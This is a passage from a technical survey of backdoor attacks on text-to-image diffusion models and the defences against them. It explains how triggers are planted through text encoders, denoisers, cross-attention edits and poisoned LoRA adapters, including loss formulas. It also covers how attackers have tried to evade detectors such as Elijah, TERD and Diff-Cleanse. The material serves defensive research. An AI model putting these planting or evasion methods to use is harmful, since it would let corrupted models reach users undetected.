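Rickrolling the Artist, a 2023 attack by Struppek and colleagues, changes only the text encoder. The trigger can be a Cyrillic "о", which looks identical to the Latin letter. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* explains that training moves the encoding of a prompt with the trigger towards that of a target prompt, while keeping the encodings of ordinary prompts unchanged. The denoiser is not modified and generates images from the encoder's output as usual, so examining the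 denoiser's weights would not reveal the backdoor. If the model is supposed to use a standard public encoder, replacing the encoder with a fresh copy removes the backdoor.

In BadT2I (2023), the attacker puts a trigger in a caption, such as an invisible zero-width space or the sentence "I like this photo.", and pairs the caption with an image that shows the target. The denoiser learns this connection through ordinary fine-tuning. The full attack also adds a loss term to preserve the model's normal behaviour, so the attacker must control the training as well as the data. *When LoRA Betrays* classes both BadT2I and BAGM (2024) as data-poisoning attacks and describes BadT2I as resource-intensive. Like BadT2I, VillanDiffusion can use a caption trigger without changing the text encoder.

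EvilEdit (2024) needs no large set of poisoned images. It edits the cross-attention matrices directly, so that the trigger produces the keys and values that the target would have produced:

$$W'_k\,c_{\text{trigger}} \approx W_k\,c_{\text{target}}, \qquad W'_v\,c_{\text{trigger}} \approx W_v\,c_{\text{target}}$$

The primes mark the edited matrices. In one test the trigger was "beautiful cat". The edit affects about 19 million of the denoiser's 860 million weights, so a defender with the original model would know which weights to check. STEBA (2026) aims to plant backdoors faster and with less memory, and has used the trigger "A Object:".

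### Backdoors in add-on files

The prompt attacks above require the victim to download a whole corrupted model. MasqLoRA, the attack in *When LoRA Betrays*, instead puts the backdoor in a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix it modifies. People share adapters for particular objects or styles, and popular ones get hundreds of thousands of downloads.

The attacker's adapter drew cars when the prompt said "car", but cats, dogs or planes when it said "cool car". Simply training an adapter on poisoned examples failed, with a success rate of 5.4%. The two phrases have very similar encodings, and an adapter has too little capacity to learn sharply different responses to them. MasqLoRA therefore moves the trigger's encoding first, by adding a term to the loss:

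$$(1-s_p)^2 + (1+s_n)^2$$

Here $s_p$ is the similarity between the trigger's encoding and the target's ("cat"), and $s_n$ is the similarity between the trigger's encoding and the harmless word's ("car"), both on a scale from −1 to 1. The term is smallest when the trigger's encoding matches the target's and points away from the harmless word's. MasqLoRA also gives poisoned examples more weight at the noisiest steps, which determine a picture's overall layout.

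With these changes, the success rate rose to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Poisoned examples made up 30% of the training set, a share the attacker can easily use because they assemble the set themselves. Adapters for artistic styles were harder to corrupt, with success rates between 75% and 88% for six kinds of harmful content in six styles. Users often combine adapters, and combining four corrupted ones reduced the success rate to 91.6% for objects and 65.5% for styles.

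A defender usually has the clean base model to compare with. The researchers measured the similarity between "car" and "cool car" with and without the adapter. A benign adapter barely changed it, while the corrupted one reduced it sharply. The check takes little compute, but it works only if the defender tests the right phrase. The corrupted adapter also had 28 million weights, compared with 11 million in the benign one, but adapters vary too much in size for this to prove anything.

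### How well do the prompt attacks work?

Two 2026 papers re-ran older attacks for comparison with their own. One is *When LoRA Betrays*. The other, by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduces an attack called SemBD. Their success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | *When LoRA Betrays* | SemBD tests by Chen and colleagues |
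|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | not tested | 97.6% |
| BadT2I | Denoiser, through captioned images | 75.2% | 53.6% |
| VillanDiffusion, caption trigger | Denoiser | not tested | 90.8% |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention matrices | 98.3% | 100% |
| MasqLoRA | Adapter | 99.8% | not tested |
| SemBD | Cross-attention matrices | not tested | 100% |

Both sets of researchers had an interest in their own attack outperforming the others. The gap of more than 20 points for BadT2I also shows how much the result depends on the choice of target, prompts and judge. *When LoRA Betrays* used a commercial AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the judge.

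What counts as success also depends on how much of the picture the attacker wants to change. BadDiffusion replaces the whole image with a fixed one, so a pixel comparison is enough to check whether the attack worked. Rickrolling can substitute a whole target prompt, which changes the scene but still lets the images vary. Other backdoors change one element and follow the rest of the prompt. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark for these attacks, has separate categories for replacing an object and adding a style. A user who asked for a dog and got a cat would notice, but might take a black-and-white picture for a harmless quirk. Defences that look for suspiciously similar outputs have the least similarity to detect when most of the picture still varies.

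### Triggers that are meanings

A defender can look for a trigger word by removing or replacing words in a prompt one at a time. SemBD makes this harder because its trigger is a meaning, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. "Across the yard, a cat gracefully pursued the butterfly" activates the backdoor, and so do other phrasings with no wording in common.

Chen and colleagues planted the backdoor with 11 paraphrases of the trigger. As in EvilEdit, they edited the cross-attention matrices, here by minimising

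$$\sum \|W' c_{\text{trigger}} - W c_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum \|W' c_{\text{part}} - W c_{\text{part}}\|^2$$

for both keys and values, leaving out the constants that weight the two. The first term makes each paraphrase act like the target prompt. In the second, $c_{\text{part}}$ is the encoding of a fragment of the trigger, such as the cat without the butterfly, and the term keeps the model's response to it unchanged. The target itself contained several objects, because a single object tends to leave a telltale pattern in the attention maps.

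All 100 new paraphrases written by GPT-5 activated the backdoor. Without the second term, incomplete versions of the trigger also activated it 78% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81% on SDXL, a larger model. With $\lambda = 0.5$, these rates fell to 3.0% and 5.7%.

A breakdown by what was missing is less favourable to the attacker:

| Part missing from the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
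|---|---|---|
| Subject | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene | 17.8% | 30.0% |

Unrelated prompts never activated the backdoor, but on SDXL, more than a third of related prompts without the cat did, as did 30% of those without the garden. A trigger that covers a range of meanings is harder to find by examining words, but ordinary users are more likely to activate it by accident because they write prompts like these.

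The usual measures of stealth also give conflicting results for SemBD. Its FID, which measures how realistic images look as a group, was 23.8 on ordinary prompts, slightly better than the clean model's 24.5. But LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look, was 0.33 between its images and the clean model's, compared with 0.18 for Rickrolling and 0.19 for EvilEdit, so SemBD changed ordinary pictures more than those attacks did.

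The backdoor's success rate was still above 90% after further training on clean data, and 97% after pruning 30% of the model. Pruning half of the model removed the backdoor but raised the FID to 47.5, so the repaired model would be of little use.

### Damage without a trigger

An attack on the text encoder can also degrade the output for prompts that contain no trigger. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) used Rickrolling to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce black-and-white pictures when the prompt contained a trigger character. When given the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, the backdoored model produced a colour picture. The attack had damaged the model's ability to produce black-and-white pictures when asked for them directly.

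They measured this with 120 prompts that asked for black-and-white pictures, made from 20 subjects and 6 ways of naming the style, and 120 control prompts with neutral words such as "photo". None contained the trigger. For each prompt $x$ they compared the clean encoder's output with the backdoored encoder's:

$$\mathrm{SDS}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\, f_{\text{backdoored}}(x)\big)$$

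This semantic drift score is 0 when the two encodings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. On average, the black-and-white prompts drifted 9.4 times as far as the controls. The ratio was 3.2 when the target was a blurry style and 1.5 when it was a dog. Nightshade, a data-poisoning attack, produced a similar pattern around its own target.

Chen and Zhu also generated images from both models with the same random seeds and used a clean copy of CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score how well each image matched its prompt. The backdoored model's scores fell significantly more on black-and-white prompts than on the controls ($p < 0.001$). Scores on the worst-affected prompts fell by about 0.10, where a typical clean score is about 0.30.

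The evidence for damage is strong for styles but weak for objects. For the dog backdoor, the difference was not significant ($p = 0.83$). Chen and Zhu argue that it still caused severe failures on a few prompts, but their figures barely support this. At the 5th percentile, dog-related prompts lost 0.026 and controls lost 0.023, and at the 1st percentile the controls did slightly worse.

The drift probably comes from a conflict between two parts of the training loss. One pulls the encodings of triggered prompts towards the target's encoding, while the other holds the encodings of a sample of ordinary prompts in place. Prompts close to the target can move along with the triggered ones if the second part does not protect them well. Chen and Zhu found that small changes of wording near the target caused unusually large changes in drift, mostly along a few directions, which fits this account.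 An attack that learned only a new token's encoding and left the rest of the encoder unchanged caused almost no drift.

Earlier evaluations missed the problem because they averaged over general captions. If 1% of the test prompts ask for black-and-white pictures and each scores 0.10 lower, the average falls by only 0.001. Claims about SemBD have the same weakness, because its low overall rate of false activation hides the near misses on SDXL. A convincing test of stealth would include many prompts close to the trigger and the target, and report the worst results as well as the mean.

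Researchers can run such a test because they know what they planted, but a defender would have to guess, perhaps by trying the styles, brands and kinds of harmful content that an attacker is most likely to choose. Measuring drift also requires the clean encoder, and a defender who has one can install it instead. The drift score is therefore more useful for judging an attack, or for finding out what a known bad encoder was meant to do, than for protecting a single user.

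## How can a defender recover the trigger from a diffusion model?

A defender who suspects that a diffusion model responds to a trigger in its starting noise can try to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself, a method called trigger inversion. Even a rough copy lets the defender see what the trigger produces and train the model to ignore it. The search for a planted vector in a GAN worked only when the defender already had the target picture. Trigger inversion in a diffusion model does not require that picture, because a noise-triggered backdoor changes the denoiser's predictions in a predictable way whatever the target is.

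### Why the method for classifiers fails

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, illustrate the difficulty with a classifier that tells cats from dogs. The standard method, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern $\tau$ that makes the classifier mistake dogs for cats:

$$\tau_{\text{cat}} = \arg\min_{\tau} \sum_{x \in \text{dogs}} \ell(\text{cat}, f(x+\tau))$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $\ell$ is its error when the target label is "cat". The defender then searches for the pattern that makes the classifier label cats as dogs. If one pattern is much smaller than the other, it is probably a planted trigger.

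Recovering a trigger from a classifier requires a list of labels to try and clean pictures to add the pattern to. A CIFAR10 classifier has ten labels, so ten searches cover every possible target. A diffusion model that makes pictures of the same size has about $10^{7398}$ possible targets, because each of 3,072 colour values can take 256 levels. Its input is noise, so there are also no pictures of a victim class to add the pattern to. A defender who doesn't know the target also can't test a pattern by counting how often it produces that target.

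### The trace in the first prediction

BadDiffusion's altered noising process ends with the trigger plus ordinary noise. At the noisiest step $T$, the denoiser's input on a poisoned example is therefore approximately $r + \epsilon$, where the defence papers take $r$ to be the trigger alone. From this input, the backdoored denoiser has learned to predict $\epsilon + \lambda_T r$. The scale $\lambda_t$ is the fraction in BadDiffusion's training target, which simplifies to

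$$\lambda_t = \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

On a common schedule of 1,000 steps, $\alpha_T$ is 0.98 and $\bar\alpha_T$ is about 0.00004, so $\lambda_T$ is about 0.50. The first prediction on a triggered input thus contains the noise plus half the trigger. Averaging over many draws of $\epsilon$ cancels the noise and leaves half the trigger:

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[M(\epsilon + r, T)] \approx \lambda_T\, r$$

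where $M$ is the denoiser. The defender doesn't know $r$, but can test whether any candidate $\tau$ has the same property. Elijah, the method that An and colleagues built on this idea, uses gradient descent to find the $\tau$ that minimises

$$\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[M(\epsilon + \tau, T)] - \lambda\tau\,\big\|$$

The search needs no images, because every input is random noise plus the candidate trigger. It also needs only the first denoising step. An and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 after trying values between 0 and 1 on some of their models. This value suits BadDiffusion, as the formula shows.

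The search is easier to follow if the picture is a single number and the trigger shifts it by 12. A real trigger can stand out this clearly, since BadDiffusion's grey square shifts each of 588 numbers by half a unit, which adds up to a distance of about 12. Ordinary noise lies near 0 and triggered noise near 12. Almost nothing of the picture remains at the noisiest step, so an ideal clean denoiser returns its input unchanged as its estimate of the noise. The backdoored denoiser does the same near 0. Near 12 it returns the input minus 6, because the backdoor requires it to predict $\epsilon + 6$ when the input is $12 + \epsilon$.

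| Candidate $\tau$ | Half of $\tau$ | Average prediction, backdoored | Mismatch | Average prediction, clean | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| 14 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 14 | 7 |

A search that starts at 10 or 14 moves to 12 in the backdoored model and to 0 in the clean model. Because 0 is a solution for both models, a search that starts too close to it can miss the trigger. Elijah starts its search from a random value between 0 and 1 at each pixel.

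The search returns some pattern for every model, clean or not, so Elijah needs a second stage. It adds the recovered pattern to fresh noise, generates 16 images and measures the average distance between pairs of them. It also measures how noisy the images are, since a clean model usually produces poor images from such a pattern. Images that are both similar and free of noise suggest a backdoor. The defender needs reference models to set the threshold for similarity. These can be clean models alone or a mix of clean models and models backdoored by other attacks.

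### What more steps add

Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, argued that Elijah discards most of the evidence, because the denoiser has to remove part of the trigger at every step. In the one-number example, the formulas give:

| Steps still to go | Trigger left in the input | Trigger in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.9 | 6.0 |
| 500 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The prediction can contain more of the trigger than the input does because the sampler subtracts only a small fraction of each prediction, about 2% at the first step.

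PureDiffusion starts from noise plus the candidate, runs the sampler to a randomly chosen step $t$ and compares the prediction there with $\lambda_t\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\big\|M(x_t(\tau,\epsilon), t) - \lambda_t\tau\big\|^2$$

The gradient has to pass back through every step in between, which takes a lot of memory. Truong and Le therefore used only the first ten steps, and *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, their 2025 extension of the method, uses the first 50. The formula gives values of $\lambda_t$ very close to 0.50 throughout those 50 steps, so the gain over Elijah probably comes from requiring the candidate to keep working for several steps rather than from a better value of $\lambda$.

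The scale depends on the attack, which the defender doesn't know. The extension gives separate formulas for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. The defender can instead copy the suspect model, plant a second backdoor with a known trigger $\hat\delta$ and measure how much of $\hat\delta$ appears in each prediction. Truong and Le found that the scale hardly changed between triggers, so the measured values should also apply to the unknown trigger, but only if the simulated attack resembles the real one. The extension offers this option to defenders who cannot see the weights, although copying and retraining a model requires access to the weights.

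In the 2024 tests on CIFAR10 models with BadDiffusion backdoors, the triggers PureDiffusion recovered worked better than Elijah's. When the real trigger was a small stop sign and the target was a pink hat, PureDiffusion's trigger produced the hat 87.5% of the time, as often as the real one, while Elijah's produced it 50% of the time. With a larger stop sign, the rates were 68.75% for PureDiffusion and 0% for Elijah. All the reported rates are multiples of 6.25%, which suggests that each trigger was tested on only 16 images.

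The recovered triggers did not look much like the originals. For the small stop sign, the distance from the real trigger was 38.8 for PureDiffusion's pattern and 39.7 for Elijah's, although the two patterns differed in how well they worked. A defender needs to find only one of the many patterns that can activate a backdoor.

The 2025 extension adds a second search, which looks for a pattern that makes the denoiser respond consistently to different draws of noise. In its tests, the first search alone found triggers that produced the target 92.8% of the time, at an average distance of 29.8 from the original triggers. Adding the second search raised the rate only to 93.1% but cut the distance to 18.3.

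### TERD and Diff-Cleanse

Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, removed the unknown scale altogether. Their method gives the denoiser two inputs with the same candidate but different noise, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$. With the right candidate, both predictions contain the same multiple of the trigger, which disappears when one subtracts them:

$$\big\|\,[M(x_t(\epsilon_1,\tau),t) - \epsilon_1] - [M(x_t(\epsilon_2,\tau),t) - \epsilon_2]\,\big\| - w\|\tau\|$$

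The last term, with weight $w$, rewards larger candidates and so keeps the search from settling on zero.

Mo and colleagues describe Elijah's value of 0.5 as a compromise between 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff, whose sampling code handles the trigger itself. But their formula gives about 0.5 for BadDiffusion on the usual schedule, so the criticism applies only to TrojDiff.

In the one-number example, an ideal backdoored denoiser would pass TERD's test with any candidate near 12, and an ideal clean one would pass with any candidate. The method presumably works because real denoisers become erratic on inputs unlike their training data. A backdoored model has trained on triggered noise, so it stays consistent on that noise as well.

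TERD searches for the trigger in two stages. The first produces a rough trigger using only the noisiest 1% of steps, where the target is almost invisible, so random noise can stand in for it. The second uses the rough trigger to generate a likely target in ten sampling steps, then replaces the noise with that image and refines the trigger. The search took 11 to 24 minutes on one A100 GPU, while training the models took 30 to 54 hours.

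TERD decides whether a model is backdoored from the recovered trigger, without using the generated images. If the trigger shifts a pixel's noise by $\tau_i$ and leaves the spread unchanged, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from ordinary noise is $\tau_i^2/2$. A trigger that covers the whole image gives a high average of this divergence over the pixels, and a small patch gives a high variance. TERD flags a model if either value is more than three standard deviations above the mean for a set of clean models. An operator can also use the recovered trigger to screen incoming noise, rejecting any input that is more probable under the triggered distribution than under the ordinary one.

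*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the finished images rather than the predictions at individual steps. It searches for a pattern that makes the generated images as similar as possible, as measured by CLIP's image encoder. Clean models also have inputs that make all their outputs alike, but those outputs tend to be plain colours or static. A second term in the search objective therefore penalises images with very low or very high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. Without this term, detection accuracy fell from at least 97% to between 51% and 75%.

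The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | Assumption about the trigger | Needed besides the suspect model | Sign of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | A fixed shift, half of it visible in the first prediction | Clean reference models, with or without backdoored ones | Triggered images are alike and not noisy |
| PureDiffusion (2025) | A fixed shift, visible at a known scale over many steps | The attack's formula or a simulated attack; clean reference models | Triggered images are at least five times closer together than ordinary ones, or the trigger is unlike noise |
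| TERD | A fixed shift of unknown scale | Clean reference models, with or without backdoored ones | The trigger is unlike noise |
| Diff-Cleanse | A fixed shift that makes outputs alike | An image encoder | At least half the triggered images are closely alike |

None of these searches needs clean images, but the reference models may be harder to get. TERD's threshold was calculated from 100 clean models, which is feasible for small CIFAR10 models. Mo and colleagues reused the CIFAR10 threshold on models that generate larger images of faces without losing accuracy, so a defender may not need a new set of clean models for every model they test.

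### How often do they detect a backdoor?

Each group reported nearly perfect results for its own method. Elijah was 98% to 100% accurate on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, which covered all three attacks on CIFAR10 and CelebA-HQ, a set of higher-resolution faces. Its accuracy was 92% to 100% when the thresholds were set from clean models alone. TERD made no errors on 100 clean and 120 backdoored CIFAR10 models, or in smaller tests on faces. Diff-Cleanse was 97% to 100% accurate on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models.

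The methods did worse when researchers with competing methods tested them. For VillanDiffusion on CIFAR10 with fast samplers, An and colleagues reported 100% accuracy for Elijah, while Jiang and colleagues measured 62%. In Mo and colleagues' TrojDiff comparison, Elijah's trained detector flagged every clean model as backdoored.

The 2025 extension compared Elijah and TERD with its own method on 100 clean and 200 backdoored CIFAR10 models. It used the attacks' default triggers, such as a grey box, and a set of harder ones, such as warning signs and a large stop sign. The shares of backdoored models detected were:

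| Attack and triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, default | 89.1% | 96.2% | 100% |
| BadDiffusion, hard | 25.0% | 11.7% | 92.6% |
| TrojDiff, default | 43.2% | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrojDiff, hard | 15.9% | 65.5% | 98.3% |
| VillanDiffusion, default | 11.5% | 88.9% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, hard | 8.2% | 5.8% | 76.2% |

Elijah wrongly flagged between 13% and 53% of the clean models, TERD up to 14% and the extension's method up to 4%.

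The researchers chose the hard triggers themselves, knowing that earlier methods struggled with some of them, so the table probably exaggerates their method's lead. The table is still good evidence that TERD's perfect score depended on easy triggers, and an attacker is free to pick a harder one, such as a warning sign. Truong and Le could not explain why some shapes are harder to recover than others, so a defender cannot tell whether a failed search means the model is clean or the trigger is hard to recover.

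### Removing the backdoor by fine-tuning

A defender who has recovered a trigger can discard the model or try to repair it. Elijah's repair keeps a frozen copy $M_f$ of the suspect denoiser as a reference and trains the original on three losses. The first makes its response to triggered noise match the copy's response to ordinary noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\|M(\epsilon+\tau) - M_f(\epsilon)\|$$

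The second keeps its response to ordinary noise unchanged, and the third is the usual diffusion loss on clean images.

The first two losses disabled the attacker's original trigger within 20 updates, but the backdoor survived. When An and colleagues ran the inversion again, they found a new pattern that still produced the target. The third loss prevents this without long training, which would damage ordinary images.

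To remove the backdoor, a defender needs the recovered trigger as well as clean images. On a CIFAR10 model with a BadDiffusion backdoor, fine-tuning on 10% of the real training data left the attack success rate close to 100%. With all three losses, the rate fell to zero within five epochs.

The defender can use the suspect model to generate the clean images for training. A backdoored diffusion model still makes good pictures from ordinary noise, and these almost never include the target. In An and colleagues' tests, training on generated images removed the backdoor as well as training on real ones did, with similar changes in FID. A defender can't do this with a classifier, because it doesn't produce images.

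### Removing the backdoor by pruning

Pruning idle units had mixed results on small GANs, partly because the defender had to guess which units served the backdoor. Diff-Cleanse uses the recovered trigger to choose. For each channel (a group of weights that produces one feature map), it estimates how much the loss would change if the channel were gone, by summing

$$\big|\theta_{ik}\,\nabla_{\theta_{ik}}\mathcal{L}\big|$$

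over the weights $\theta_{ik}$ in channel $i$, with the gradients accumulated over the noisiest steps. It does this once for clean inputs and once for triggered ones, and removes the channels that matter much more for the triggered inputs.

Removing 1% to 2% of the channels was enough, while an existing method that removes the channels least useful for clean images had to remove 5% to 13%. Diff-Cleanse then fine-tunes the model for 40 epochs on 3,000 to 6,000 images that the suspect model generated, using the unpruned model's predictions as a guide. On CIFAR10, pruning took about a minute and fine-tuning about 40 minutes.

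Jiang and colleagues removed whole channels because setting selected weights to zero had failed. In one test of zeroing weights, the backdoor changed but remained, and the target began to appear in pictures made from ordinary noise.

The two groups reported these changes after repair:

| Attack and model | Elijah: attack success | Elijah: FID | Diff-Cleanse: attack success | Diff-Cleanse: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
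| BadDiffusion, CIFAR10 | −100% | 0% | −1.00 | +3.5 |
| BadDiffusion, CelebA-HQ | −100% | +10% | −1.00 | +3.1 |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR10, original sampler | −100% | +4% | −1.00 | +4.1 |
| VillanDiffusion, CIFAR10, fast samplers | −100% | +17% | −0.96 | +2.8 |
| VillanDiffusion, CelebA-HQ, latent diffusion | −100% | −31% | −0.96 | +3.8 |

Elijah's figures are relative changes, while Diff-Cleanse's FID changes appear to be in points, so the columns are not directly comparable. BadDiffusion models with a 10% poison rate had FIDs between about 7 and 11 on CIFAR10 in the original attack paper. If Diff-Cleanse's models started in that range, a rise of 3.5 points would be a noticeable loss of quality, larger than any change in Elijah's column.

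Diff-Cleanse reduced attack success the least, by 0.78, against TrojDiff on CelebA faces with a fast sampler. It may still have removed the whole backdoor. Some of the targets were categories of face, and the classifier used to identify them was only about 80% accurate, so the measured success rate may not have been much higher than 0.78 before the defense.

A roughly recovered trigger may be good enough for removing a backdoor even when it is too weak for detecting one. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, pruning brought the real trigger's success close to zero even when the recovered trigger seldom produced the target. A defender who suspects a model could therefore prune it without first confirming that it has a backdoor, with some loss of image quality.

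### Attackers who know the defence

An and colleagues tried two ways to evade Elijah, which examines only the noisiest step, the first one in sampling. One attack added a penalty for any shift at that step. The other trained that step on clean data alone and introduced the trigger one step later. Both backdoors failed because the sampler has to pass through the first step and carry the trigger into the next one.

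Mo and colleagues tested TERD against an attacker who weakens the trigger so that triggered noise looks more like ordinary noise. When they scaled a TrojDiff trigger down to a tenth of its strength, TERD's detection rate fell, but the model's ordinary pictures also got much worse. They concluded that a person would notice the damage.

The 2025 extension reports less reassuring results. When the attacker limited the trigger's size to make it resemble noise, a trigger test modelled on TERD's caught only 23.7% of the backdoored models, while a test that compared the generated images caught 96.5%. When the attacker planted three targets instead of one, the trigger test caught 97.1% and the image test caught 52.5%.

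Flagging a model when either test flags it caught at least 97% of backdoored models in both cases, which is a good reason to use two different tests. However, the reported false alarms for this combination can't be right. With three targets, the image test alone wrongly flagged 6.8% of clean models and the combination only 1.1%, but the combination should flag every model that the image test flags.

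In a test of Diff-Cleanse, the attacker added a training penalty for differences between the denoiser's responses to clean and triggered noise. A strong penalty ruined the training. With two weaker penalties, Diff-Cleanse still detected and removed the backdoor, and the FID rose by 3.8 and 3.0 points, compared with 2.2 without the penalty. The test used one trigger and one target, and the attack was aimed at the pruning stage. An attacker could instead try to evade detection by choosing a plain black image as the target, because the entropy term would steer the search away from it.

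Varied targets are another possible weakness. Diff-Cleanse detected all the TrojDiff models whose target was a category, such as horses, but Jiang and colleagues had lowered the similarity threshold from 0.9 to 0.75 for those attacks, and a real defender would not know when to lower it.

### Triggers that are not a fixed shift in the noise

All four methods add one candidate pattern to every noise sample, and their tests used the three attacks that work this way. *BackdoorDM* describes Elijah and TERD as aimed mainly at those attacks. If a backdoor responds to something other than a pattern added to the noise, these methods have no fixed shift to recover.

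*BadRSSD* (2026) presents an attack that links the trigger to the target through the model's compressed internal representation of images. It reports that TERD fails against this attack because the effective trigger resembles a faint, unstructured disturbance spread over the whole image. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence about TERD because the paper describes TERD as a search in which the target is already known, while TERD's actual loss doesn't use the target.

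The hidden channel in *Watch Your Step* is a clearer exception, because the step number carries its signal and the noise can be ordinary. Attacks on the prompt also fall outside the assumption. Mo and colleagues excluded them, arguing that a defender could easily stop them by cleaning the text encoder or having people inspect the results. That was too optimistic, because BadT2I, EvilEdit and SemBD plant the backdoor in the denoiser, so cleaning the text encoder does not remove it.

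## Can a running text-to-image system recognise a prompt that carries a trigger?

Trigger inversion can't recover a trigger in the prompt, so most defences for text-to-image models check each prompt as it arrives. The operator records what happens inside the model as it generates the image, or examines the finished image, and computes a suspicion score. If the score crosses a threshold, the operator can withhold the image. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, but the backdoor has to cause a measurable change.

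### Attention maps

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented *T2IShield*, which they believe was the first detector of triggered prompts for text-to-image systems. It uses cross-attention maps, which show where each word influences the picture. Words such as "dog" and "beach" normally produce maps of different shapes, but when a prompt contains a trigger, the other words' maps come to resemble the trigger's. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the trigger has to suppress the rest of the prompt to produce its own target.

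They average each token's map over 50 denoising steps and measure how far the maps lie from their mean:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\|M^{(i)} - \bar M\|$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens, $M^{(i)}$ is the map for token $i$ and $\bar M$ is the mean map. A low $F$ means the maps look alike, which suggests a trigger. The $F$ values for 3,000 ordinary and 3,000 triggered prompts still overlapped considerably. A second version uses the covariance of the maps, which captures more of their structure, and trains a linear classifier on both kinds of prompt.

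T2IShield reached an F1 score of 88.9%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged prompts that carry a trigger, with recall, the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags. The classifier was trained and tested on the same two attacks, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, so the score doesn't measure how well it would recognise a new attack.

To find the trigger in a flagged prompt, T2IShield cuts the prompt in half and generates a picture from the first half. If the picture resembles the one from the full prompt, the trigger is probably in that half, and the search continues there. Otherwise, T2IShield tries the second half. If neither half gives a similar picture, it treats the prompt as a false alarm. Searching a 16-token prompt takes at most eight extra pictures, but the search could miss a trigger such as "beautiful cat" if the cut falls between its two words.

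A later paper by the same group looks at how the maps change during denoising. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, concentrate on a marker that the text encoder puts at the end of every prompt, which summarises its meaning. With an ordinary prompt, attention moves fairly quickly from this marker to the important words. With a triggered one, it moves more slowly. The simpler version of their score adds up, over a few early steps,

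$$\|M_L^{t+1} - M_L^{t}\| - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\|M_i^{t+1} - M_i^{t}\|$$

where $M_L^t$ is the end marker's map at step $t$. The score is usually positive for ordinary prompts, because the marker's map changes faster than the others, and negative for triggered ones. A more elaborate version also models how the maps influence one another.

Dynamic Attention Analysis had an average F1 of 79.5% across five attacks, compared with 41.5% for the best earlier method. The low score for earlier methods suggests that T2IShield's result on two attacks did not generalise to a wider range. One of the five attacks, IBA, uses sentence structure as its trigger, so "The child at table drew on big paper" activates the backdoor but "The child drew on big paper at table" does not.

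### Neurons and noise predictions

NaviT2I (2025) looks for a word that has an unusually large effect on the model's neurons. According to *Backdoor Sentinel*, the method masks words in the prompt and measures how much the neurons' activity changes at the first denoising step. This takes about as much computation as seven denoising steps for a typical prompt, and more for a longer one, whereas T2IShield needs all 50 steps. But NaviT2I can miss a backdoor that has little effect at the first step.

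Backdoor Sentinel follows the noise predictions through more of the process. It measures how much the prediction $\hat\epsilon$ changes from one step to the next:

$$\mathrm{TNC}_t = \mathrm{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t, \hat\epsilon_{t-1})$$

MSE is the mean squared error, and TNC stands for temporal noise consistency. With ordinary prompts these changes follow a stable pattern, while a trigger causes a spike at certain steps. The detector flags a prompt if any value in roughly the first 60% of denoising exceeds

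$$\tau_t = \mu_t + k_t\sigma_t$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation at that step for 500 clean prompts. The multiplier $k_t$ runs from 2.5 at the most variable steps to 6 at the steadiest. A fixed multiplier of 3 would be risky because the detector makes about 30 comparisons. If the values were independent and normally distributed, about 4% of clean prompts would exceed the limit at least once by chance.

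Backdoor Sentinel is meant for an outside auditor who receives the model's noise predictions but not its weights. This "grey-box" audit depends on the company supplying honest logs. The clean baseline must also use the same guidance setting as the audited runs. This setting controls how strictly the model follows the prompt, and changing it changes the size of the noise predictions.

### NDDL step by step

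*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026) describes Normal Diffusion Dynamics Learning (NDDL), which learns what usually happens between one denoising step and the next instead of looking for a particular sign of a backdoor. NDDL learns from clean prompts only and needs no examples of attacks, but it does require white-box access.

At each step $t$, NDDL reduces the model's state to a short list of numbers, $r_t$, which has three parts:

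| Part | What the numbers describe |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention | How concentrated the attention is, how complex the maps are, how much attention each token gets, and how much the layer's parallel attention units differ |
| Partly denoised image | Its size in each channel, how much it has just changed, whether that change is speeding up or slowing down, and its balance of coarse and fine detail |
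| Predicted noise | Its size and spread in each channel, how much it has just changed, and its balance of coarse and fine detail |

The attention numbers come only from the first cross-attention layer. NDDL rescales every number using its typical value and spread on clean prompts, then adjusts the three parts so that the longest does not dominate.

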